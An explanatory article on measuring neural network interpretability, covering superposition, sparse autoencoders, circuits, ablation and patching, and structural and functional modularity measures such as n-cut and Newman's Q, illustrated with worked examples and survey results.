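# Measuring neural network interpretability and explaining networks automatically with language models

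## Neurons, features and circuits, and the two ways to measure interpretability

The interpretability of a neural network is the degree to which people can understand how it turns inputs into outputs. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set during training by repeated small corrections on example data. Anyone with access to a trained network can read these numbers, but reading them doesn't reveal what they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. Its researchers measure interpretability in two ways. Some compute a metric from the network's own structure. Others take a written description of one part of the network, now usually produced by a language model, and score how well it predicts what that part does.

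### A small network

A made-up network scores how likely a photograph is to show a car. It has two inputs. The first is 1 if the photograph shows wheels and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the same for windows. Two neurons sit between the inputs and the score. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called the weight for that input, then adds the results and a constant. It passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, here the ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero.

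- A = ReLU(2 × wheels + 2 × windows − 3)
- B = ReLU(2 × windows − 2 × wheels − 1)
- car score = 2A − B

| Wheels | Windows | A | B | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a given input. Neuron A fires (has an activation above zero) only when wheels and windows appear together, while neuron B fires for windows without wheels, as in a picture of a house. The two neurons form a layer. The layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

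### How a transformer computes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, and every later layer adds another vector to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the current total by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its result. The stream does no processing of its own. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still uses this description and builds on it with a formal proposition that components in different layers can communicate only through the stream.

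The layers come in pairs. The first in each pair is an attention layer, made of several attention heads working in parallel. At each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from their streams, and adds it to the current token's stream. This moves information between tokens. For example, in "The capital of France is", a head could carry information about France to the final word, where the model has to produce an answer.

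The second layer of the pair is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which handles each token separately and, like the car network, applies input weights, a non-linear function and then output weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum, n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …, where n₁ is the activation of the first neuron and w₁ is a fixed vector scaled by that activation. Understanding a neuron therefore means knowing which inputs make it fire and what it adds to the stream when it does. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the scores into probabilities.

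The word "neuron" refers to the hidden units of the MLP and not to the dimensions of the residual stream, because the stream's axes are arbitrary. One could rotate the whole stream and counter-rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave the same with different numbers in each dimension. The non-linear function in an MLP breaks this symmetry by acting on each neuron separately, which gives researchers some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something.

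### Features and superposition

A single neuron often has no one clear meaning. In a small language model, researchers found a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They call such a neuron polysemantic. Researchers can instead study features, which are directions in activation space treated as units of meaning. A feature may or may not line up with a single neuron. In a classic example from word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

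Defining a feature as a direction leaves open which directions count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three answers. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because a mixture of cat and car would be as good a feature as cat. The second, "any property people can understand", is too narrow because a protein-folding model might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They leaned towards the third, "any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but admitted that it was slightly circular.

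The same paper gives the best-known explanation of why neurons become polysemantic, the superposition hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The paper describes a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were often active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

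The pentagon fits five features into two dimensions, but the features interfere with each other. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, a readout along either neighbour gives about 0.31 instead of 0, and a readout along either of the two far directions gives about −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative values, and adding a small negative constant before the ReLU can remove the 0.31. This correction fails when several features are active at once and their errors add up, which is why sparsity (each feature being absent most of the time) matters. The arrangement also produces polysemanticity. If the two dimensions were neurons, and the first feature pointed along the first of them, that neuron's activation would rise with three of the five features.

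A space of n dimensions has at most n directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. These extra directions are useful in transformers because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and dozens of such layers share one stream.

These results don't prove that large models work as the toy model does, and the toy-model paper says it is very unclear what would generalise. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that superposition may cause some polysemantic neurons but is not the same phenomenon as polysemanticity. Some neurons with a single meaning also formed in the toy networks.

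### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

If superposition holds, the features should be recoverable. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a search for a set of directions such that a few of them, suitably scaled, add up to each activation vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set. Its first half turns an activation vector a into a long list of feature activations f₁, f₂, …, most of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the vector as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are the learned directions, together called the dictionary. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero. Given enough two-number vectors from the pentagon network, an SAE with five directions could in principle find the five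 features.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and obtained more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons, including separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The vectors rebuilt from such features only approximate the original activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

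A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. *Zoom In*, an article on an image-recognition network, traces how the network recognises a car from wheels and windows, and a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reproduces a diagram of this circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The components are groups of attention heads, each with its own function and a short description written by people.

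### Testing what a component does

A neuron may fire on pictures of cars without affecting the car score, so activations alone don't show whether it matters to the output. Ablation means removing a component's activation and recording what changes. For a photograph with wheels and windows, setting A to zero in the small network lowers the car score from 2 to 0, while setting B to zero changes nothing. For a photograph with windows alone, setting B to zero raises the score from −1 to 0. A component can look useless or important depending on the test inputs.

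Zero is also an arbitrary replacement, and in a large network it may create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. Many researchers therefore substitute the component's average activation over a set of inputs, or its activation on one other input. The second option is called patching. If we run the small network on windows alone but give A the activation it has when wheels are also present, the score goes from −1 to 1. In a language model, we can run "The capital of France is" and insert a component's activation from "The capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The test can't show whether the component also carries information that the two prompts share, such as that the answer is a city.

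Ferrando and colleagues list other weaknesses of patching. Someone has to design the pairs of inputs. Later components sometimes compensate for the damage, so a component that normally matters appears unimportant. And each patch requires a separate run of the model, which is impractical when there are millions of components.

Gradient attribution is a substitute that takes less computation. It measures how fast the output changes as one input or activation changes slightly, then multiplies that slope by the size of the full change. One such method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of patching every connection in a model from two forward runs and one backward run. But the slope is only reliable for small changes. In the small network, with wheels and windows both present, the slope for wheels is 4, so the method predicts that removing the wheels will lower the score by 4, but the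 true drop is 3. With wheels alone, the slope for windows is zero, yet adding windows raises the score from 0 to 2. Large networks can show the same error, and Sharkey and colleagues cite tests in which some gradient methods produced attributions that did not depend on the model at all.

### Structural measures and explanation scores

Structural measures are calculated from a network's weights or activations, without describing the network in words. They measure how cleanly the network splits into modules (groups of units more strongly connected to one another than to the rest), how many dimensions its activations occupy, or how many of its weights are zero. One of them, the n-cut, is the total weight of the connections that must be cut to split the network into groups. The car network would score badly on any such measure, because A and B share both inputs and the output.

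An explanation score measures how well a description of a neuron predicts its activations. Usually, one language model, the explainer, writes the description, and another, the simulator, predicts activations from it. The description "fires when the photograph shows wheels and windows together" predicts all four of neuron A's activations in the table. The description "fires when the photograph shows windows" is wrong about how the neuron works, yet it predicts three of the four activations correctly, and its predictions correlate with the true values at 0.58. Neither explanation score measures A's effect on the car score, which requires ablation or patching.

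People want such numbers partly because they need a common scale to test whether SAE features make better units than neurons, or whether one way of training yields a more understandable network than another. The other reason is that networks have too many units for one person to inspect. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is small by later standards, has 307,200 MLP neurons. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need 25,600 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work, to look at each once. The 16 million features of the GPT-4 dictionary would take over 600 years.

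Both kinds of measurement are harder because researchers have no agreed definition of "interpretable". Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve some practical goal with it. This standard is sensible, but nobody can measure it directly from a weight matrix or a paragraph of text, so every measure in use is a proxy for it.

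Sparsity is an imperfect proxy for interpretability. SAE training rewards sparse features on the assumption that they are easier to understand. Under enough pressure, it can produce one feature for "elephant" and another for "begins with e, except elephant". This saves an activation each time "elephant" appears, but the second feature's description is stranger than "begins with e". Structural measures can also depend on arbitrary choices. For example, rotating the residual stream changes how many of a model's weights are near zero without changing its behaviour. Part of the problem with explanation scores is the second language model, the simulator. Feldhus and Kopf note that a high score may reflect either a good description or the simulator's own skill at guessing patterns.

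A measure of interpretability therefore needs independent evidence that it works. One test is to compile a simple program into a network's weights and check whether the method recovers the program. Another is whether the description is useful in practice, for instance whether it helps someone predict the effect of an ablation, or fix a fault in the model better than they could with a simpler tool. Sharkey and colleagues found that fair comparisons of practical usefulness were still uncommon, and that interpretability tools had not been consistently useful in the comparisons researchers had run.

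## Measuring modularity from a network's weights

A network that splits cleanly into modules should be easier to understand, because a person could study each module separately and then look at the few connections between them. One method for finding modules uses only the network's weights. It treats the network as a graph, divides its units into groups, and calculates how much of the connection weight runs between groups.

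### From network to graph

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, which can have weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) turned an MLP into a graph by making every input, neuron and output a node. Undirected edges connect nodes in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between those two nodes. The graph leaves out biases and any neuron that has lost all its connections.

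A convolutional network (CNN) needs a different choice of node. Each layer slides small grids of weights across an image and produces several channels, which are maps of where some pattern appears. Filan and colleagues made each channel a node. They set the strength of the edge between two channels to the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the grid that links them.

A small example network has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, c and d. The weights from a to c and from b to d are 0.9, and the weights from a to d and from b to c are 0.1. The natural split puts a with c and b with d.

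### Scoring a split

The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its nodes' degrees. For a split into k groups X₁, …, Xₖ, the normalised cut is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group Xᵢ. In the example every node has degree 1, so each group has volume 2. The edges a–d and b–c cross the split and have a total weight of 0.2. The n-cut is therefore 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2.

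The n-cut lies between 0 and k. Dividing it by k gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, which here is 10%. Dividing by volume also stops the method from splitting off a single weakly connected node, because all of that node's weight would cross the cut and the node would add 1 to the score, the maximum for one group.

Network scientists often use another score, Newman's modularity Q. It compares the weight inside groups with the weight one would expect by chance:

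Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m) δᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the edge weight between nodes i and j, dᵢ is the degree of node i, and m is the total edge weight. The term δᵢⱼ is 1 if the two nodes share a group and 0 otherwise. The term dᵢdⱼ/2m is the edge weight expected if each node kept its degree but connected at random. In the example, m is 2. The group {a, c} holds 0.9/2 = 0.45 of the edge weight, and the share expected by chance is (2/4)² = 0.25, so the group contributes 0.2. The other group contributes the same, so Q = 0.4.

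The n-cut and modularity (Q) are closely related. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) summarises a proof that, for a fixed number of groups, minimising the n-cut is the same as maximising a version of modularity that divides each group's contribution by its volume. With the n-cut, researchers must fix the number of groups, k, in advance, because putting every node in one group gives an n-cut of 0, the best possible value. That grouping also has a Q of 0, but a good split can score higher, so maximising Q can also determine the number of groups. The Louvain algorithm does this by repeatedly moving nodes between groups and merging groups as long as Q rises.

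A weakness of Q is that its chance model ignores a network's layers. It gives an expected weight of 0.25 between a and b, although two inputs can never connect. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied Louvain to small MLPs that choose moves in grid games. The groups it found covered too few layers, partly because each input connects to so many neurons. They got better results by leaving the inputs out at first and then assigning each one to the group it was most strongly connected to.

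### Finding the split with spectral clustering

A real network has too many possible splits to try them all, and no known efficient method always finds the one with the lowest n-cut (the problem is NP-hard). Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds an approximate answer in three steps.

1. Write the edge weights as a matrix A and the degrees as a diagonal matrix D, and compute the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
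2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every node, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected nodes receive similar numbers.
3. Treat each node's k numbers as coordinates and group nearby nodes with k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting points into clusters.

In the example, the first eigenvector gives every node the same number and has eigenvalue 0. The second has eigenvalue 0.2 and gives 1 to a and c, and −1 to b and d. With k = 2, k-means then recovers the natural split.

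### Absolute and relative clusterability

Filan and colleagues call a network more absolutely clusterable when its n-cut is lower. The n-cut alone can be misleading, because any unevenness in the weights lowers it. Pruning, which sets a network's less important weights to zero, would lower the n-cut even if the weights were chosen at random. Researchers must therefore compare a network's n-cut with those of networks that have the same weights arranged differently.

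If we shuffle the four weights in the example so that a has both 0.9s and b has both 0.1s, the old split has an n-cut of 1.19. The best two-way split separates b from everything else, with an n-cut of 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/3.8, or about 1.05. The original network's 0.2 therefore came from the arrangement of its weights, not their sizes.

For each trained MLP, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within every layer to make 50 random networks, then clustered each one and calculated its n-cut. A trained network is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with these 50. If it is lower than all of them, the p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02. One shuffle would not be enough, because a shuffled network can be modular by luck. In the example, two of the six possible arrangements of the four weights give an n-cut of 0.2, so a network this small could never pass the test. Such coincidences are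 rare in a network with thousands of weights.

### Image classifiers in 2020 and 2021

The method first appeared in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which *Clusterability in Neural Networks* later replaced. The 2020 experiments used MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, pruned until 90% of the weights were zero. The paper split each network into four clusters and compared it with 320 shuffles. All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) had a lower n-cut than every shuffle, as did seven of the ten trained on MNIST (handwritten digits). On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, only one of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than every shuffle, and five had a higher n-cut than every shuffle, making them less clusterable.

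Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, made the CIFAR-10 networks more modular, although one might expect it to spread connections widely and make them less so. Nine of the ten networks trained this way were more modular than all their shuffles. Even so, the paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The 2021 experiments used 12 clusters and 50 shuffles, and covered more kinds of network. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five training runs. L1 and L2 regularisation are penalties on large weights, and VGG-16 is a CNN with 16 layers.

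| Network and data | Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | No pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | L1 and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L2, no pruning | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
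| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

MLPs with random initial weights had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of a typical group's edge weight left the group. Training with dropout and pruning reduced this to about 70%. Pruning made small CNNs more clusterable in absolute terms, but not relative to versions of the same networks with shuffled weights. Most of the VGG-16 networks were also not more clusterable than their shuffled versions, and the exceptions were mainly networks trained with both dropout and pruning.

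The shuffled n-cuts of 2.72 and 3.60 look suspicious. Filan and colleagues sometimes found n-cuts near zero in networks trained with L2, because the algorithm had separated a few tiny, almost disconnected groups from the rest. They discarded those networks and trained new ones. Something similar may have happened in the shuffled copies. If so, comparing the trained network with them reveals little about it.

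Filan and colleagues also tested six large CNNs that other people had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but the differences were small. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for its shuffles. That difference is highly significant because the shuffles varied by only about 0.001, yet the share of edge weight leaving a group was just half a percentage point lower than in the shuffles.

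Experiments suggest that clusterability develops as a network learns and is not an automatic result of the training algorithm. After pruning, MLPs that failed to learn a dataset of random images with random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the dataset was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised it and were more clusterable than their shuffles.

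Modularity also depends on the task. In one dataset, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which it could do by processing the halves separately. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffled average. It was only 0.11 below when both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. With pictures of clothing, the two tasks differed much less (0.41 against 0.35). A third test mixed digits with images of vertical lines, in the hope that separate regions would handle each type. The n-cuts fell between those for the two datasets alone, so there was no sign of extra modularity.

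The starting weights can also make a network more modular. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, then strengthened the initial weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. After ordinary training and pruning, MLPs on MNIST had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled versions of the same networks, with no loss of accuracy. The method had much less effect on CNNs. The low n-cut in these MLPs partly reflects groups that existed before training.

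### Transformers in 2026

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, applied the same method to DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, making a separate graph for each of the model's 12 MLP layers. Each graph had 768 inputs from the residual stream, 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs. Zhang measured modularity as the difference between the average n-cut of 20 shuffled copies and the n-cut of the real weights, again with 12 clusters.

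The original model had an average gap of 0.27, which means that the share of a group's edge weight leaving the group was only about two percentage points lower than in a shuffled copy. The gap was much larger in the first three layers (about 0.45) than in the last (0.12). Pruning 70% of the weights and then retraining doubled the average gap to 0.54, and pruning 90% raised it to 1.03, although that model lost about 20 points of accuracy. Retraining without pruning left the gap at 0.27.

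Zhang then used a stricter baseline that kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the remaining weights. The gap at 70% pruning fell from 0.54 to 0.33, so most of the extra modularity came from which weights the pruning had removed. Filan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in MLPs, whose n-cuts were lower than those of both ordinary shuffles and shuffles that kept the zeros in place.

More modular weights did not make the model's decisions simpler. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for a circuit, a small set of activations that was enough to reproduce the model's decisions about that class. In the original model, the circuits contained 15% of the activations on average. In the pruned models, circuits that reproduced the decisions equally accurately were slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. This is direct evidence against using n-cut alone as a measure of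 interpretability, at least for pruned vision transformers.

Zhang's graph also depends on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream, so rotating the stream would change its edges. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used a measure of connection that avoids this problem. If an earlier attention head writes to the stream through a matrix W and a later head reads from it through a matrix R, the coupling between them is

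C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the later head reads the same directions that the earlier one writes to most strongly. A rotation of the stream cancels out in the product RW, and dividing by the sizes of the two matrices removes the effect of scaling either one.

Wang applied this to GPT-2 small, with its 144 attention heads as the nodes. Each pair of heads in different layers had three possible edges, because the later head reads the stream separately to compute its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it passes on. About 47% of the possible edges were significantly stronger than random orientation would predict. Keeping them all would have made the network dense, so Wang kept only edges that were unusually strong compared with others of the same type and layer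 distance. This left 1,051 of the 28,512 possible edges.

The Louvain algorithm divided this graph into the same five communities, or nearly the same, from ten random starts. The division alone is weak evidence of modules, since maximising Q finds some communities even in random graphs. But each community spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the communities did not simply correspond to layers. One community contained all five heads known to copy repeated text, and Wang confirmed by ablation that it matters for copying. This result is stronger evidence than the division alone, but Wang ablated only one community, and chose it because its function was already known.

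### Choices that change the score

Whether a network appears modular can depend on the number of clusters, k. Filan and colleagues repeated their tests on 40 pruned MLPs with different values of k. With four clusters, 37 of the networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffled versions. All 40 did with seven clusters, and none did with two. A likely reason is that the two-way split with the lowest n-cut separates early layers from late ones. If all the weights in these MLPs were equal, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34, close to the 0.31 to 0.33 that the researchers measured. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change the total weight crossing that cut, so the trained network's n-cut would be no lower than those of its shuffled versions.

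Some researchers choose k from the data. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) tries every number from 2 to 10 and keeps the split with the highest modularity. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) looks for the largest jump between successive eigenvalues of the Laplacian. In the four-node example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2, and the large jump after the second suggests two groups. Trying several values and keeping the best also raises the score of a random network, so a fair comparison must run the same search on the baseline.

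A more basic problem is that the n-cut depends on how large one layer's weights are relative to another's. Multiplying all the weights in a network by the same number doesn't change the n-cut. But in a ReLU network, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, which can change the n-cut without changing the function the network computes. Suppose we add two hidden neurons to the example, keeping the weights 0.9 and 0.1 in the first layer and setting every weight in the second layer to 0.5. Splitting this network down the middle gives an n-cut of 0.6. If we make the first layer's weights ten times larger and the second's ten times smaller, the same split gives 0.21. If we do the reverse, it gives 0.99.

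One remedy is to fix the scale before measuring. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have a low n-cut, they rescaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights to a standard size and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. Without this step, training could lower the n-cut just by rescaling layers. The Poisson-noise paper also rescales each neuron's incoming weights to a standard length before computing the Laplacian.

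Taking absolute values also discards the sign of each weight. In the car network, wheels excite neuron A with a weight of 2 and suppress neuron B with a weight of −2, but the graph would show two identical edges. The paper on Dale's principle (the observation that a biological neuron usually either excites or inhibits all its targets) calculates modularity separately for positive and negative weights and subtracts the second from the first. A group then scores well if its members excite each other and inhibit mainly units outside it.

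However researchers change the graph, it can't show which inputs the network will receive. The 2020 paper treats this as an advantage, because researchers can measure modularity without choosing a dataset. But if a and b always have the same value in practice, c and d do too, and the two apparent modules do the same job. Wang similarly points out that a transformer's weights show which channels of communication are possible, but not how much the model uses them on real text. To find out whether two groups do different things, researchers have to run the network and examine or ablate its activations.

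## Measuring modularity from what the units do

Groups of units with few connections between them may not have separate functions, because even a few connections can carry a lot of information. Conversely, an input can have strong connections to an output but no influence on it, if positive and negative effects along different paths cancel. To measure functional modularity, researchers compare what drives each unit, what each unit affects, or what the network can no longer do when that unit is removed.

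### How much structural separation specialisation needs

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether separate wiring leads to separate functions. They built small networks from two 25-neuron modules and showed each module a picture of a different handwritten digit. Whether the two digits had the same parity (both odd or both even) determined which of them was the correct answer. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and needed only one bit of information from the other.

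Each module had dense internal connections, and the researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed. The modularity score Q was then (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which rises from 0 when all of these connections exist to 0.5 when none do.

They measured specialisation by training a classifier to read each digit from a module's activations, and also with an ablation test and a correlation test. All three gave similar results. Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. At a Q of 0.4, about 11% of the possible connections between these modules exist, or roughly 70 of 625 in each direction. That is far more than exchanging one bit requires.

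The modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since recognising one then helped to identify the other. If both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly when each module was too small to recognise both digits on its own. In networks with many connections between the modules, specialisation also changed within a single run, dropping as soon as the modules began to communicate.

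In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) found that networks can compute separate functions without separate wiring. They trained MLPs on a logical function in which two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two outputs only on the remaining inputs. After the networks had learned it perfectly, the researchers multiplied the absolute weights along each path from an input to an output and summed the products for each input-output pair. In networks with one hidden layer, the sums were smaller for unrelated pairs than for related ones. The researchers could not confirm this difference in networks with two or three hidden layers.

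### Clustering units by similarity

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, defined a module as a cluster of units with similar functions. They tested two measures of upstream similarity, which depends on what drives the units, and two of downstream similarity, which depends on what the units affect.

| Measure | Type | Two units are similar if |
|---|---|---|
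| Covariance | Upstream | their activations vary together across inputs |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | the same small changes to an input affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | small changes to either one affect the same outputs |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | the effect of one on the network's error depends on the activation of the other |

They used each measure in a raw form and in a normalised form that runs from 0 to 1, making eight in total.

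The measures can give opposite extremes for the same pair of neurons, as they do for A and B in the small car network. No photograph makes both neurons fire, so no small change to an input affects both, and their normalised input sensitivity is 0. Their normalised covariance over the four possible photographs is 0.33. Both neurons affect the car score, so their normalised output sensitivity is 1. This last value is always 1 for neurons that feed directly into a network's only output, but it has a wider range in networks with several outputs.

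For each hidden layer, Lange and colleagues treated the table of similarities between units as a graph, with similarity in place of connection weight, and searched for the grouping with the highest Q. They did this for 249 MLPs that classified handwritten digits and for 500 untrained networks as a comparison.

Dropout raised Q more than L1 or L2 regularisation did, especially with the upstream measures, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps because a copy could replace a unit that dropout had switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why Filan and colleagues found more clusterable weights in networks trained with dropout. A high Q can therefore indicate redundancy rather than modularity in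 the usual sense.

The upstream measures mostly produced similar clusters to one another, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream ones. This difference was slightly larger in the untrained networks, so training did not cause it. A researcher who finds modules by correlating activations therefore can't assume that the units in each module have similar effects on the output.

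### Removing a cluster

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, used ablation to test whether image classifiers need the clusters that such methods find. They clustered the units either by their weights or by correlations between their activations, and split each cluster by layer. They removed each of these smaller clusters and compared the damage with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

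They measured the overall drop in accuracy and the gap between the drops for the most and least affected classes. A cluster that specialised in recognising cats, for example, should produce a large gap.

To combine the results, they ranked each cluster against its 19 random groups and turned the rank into a percentile p, which is low if the cluster did more damage than most of them. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p over all n clusters:

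F = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ

If clusters are no different from random groups, F is about 0.98. If removing a cluster does more damage than removing any of its 19 random groups, the cluster has a p of 0.025 and contributes 3.69 to the average. If removing it does less damage than removing any of them, it contributes only 0.03. With half the clusters of each kind, F would be 1.86, even though the clusters would rank no higher than random groups on average. The researchers therefore also calculated an effect measure, the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from removing a cluster and μ is the average damage from removing its random groups. A value of 1 means the two are equal.

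The table shows the results for clusters that the researchers found from the weights of the whole network.

| Network and data | Accuracy drop, F | Accuracy drop, effect | Class gap, F | Class gap, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
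| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

All five kinds of network had more highly important clusters than expected by chance, but in three of them, removing the typical cluster did less damage than removing a random group. The damage was rarely specific to a class, and in all five, the typical class gap was smaller than for random groups. Clusters based on activations did about as well as clusters based on weights, so the extra information from running the network did not improve the clusters.

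For each cluster, Hod and colleagues also generated an image that activated its units as strongly as possible. In most of the networks, clusters responded somewhat more strongly to their images than random groups of units did to theirs. The units in a cluster may therefore respond to related features of an image, even if those features don't correspond to any one class.

### Learning which weights a task needs

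One unit can serve two functions through different weights, so Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules made of weights instead of units. They froze a trained network, gave each weight an adjustable probability of being kept, and trained these probabilities on one subtask. A penalty pushed the probabilities down so that only the weights needed for the subtask would remain. The resulting mask keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Inverting the mask removes the weights needed for the subtask, which shows whether other subtasks also depend on them.

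They measured the overlap between two masks by intersection over union, which is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. This can be low even when one mask lies entirely inside the other, so they also divided the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask. For example, a network that could add or multiply two-digit numbers used 3.8 times as many weights for multiplication as for addition. Even if multiplication had used every addition weight, the intersection over union would have been only 0.26. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, which suggests some specialisation.

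Another network learned to compute a + b and c + d from separate inputs. It could have used the same weights for both sums, because the researchers presented only one pair of numbers at a time. But when they removed the weights needed for a + b, accuracy fell to 20% on that sum and was still 94% on the other, so the network had largely learned addition twice. Separate modules don't necessarily make a network easier to understand, since someone studying this one would have to work out two mechanisms for the same operation.

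The method also found weights specific to single classes in CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on the data with one class left out, and the masked networks became much worse at recognizing that class but only slightly worse at recognizing the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, a network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

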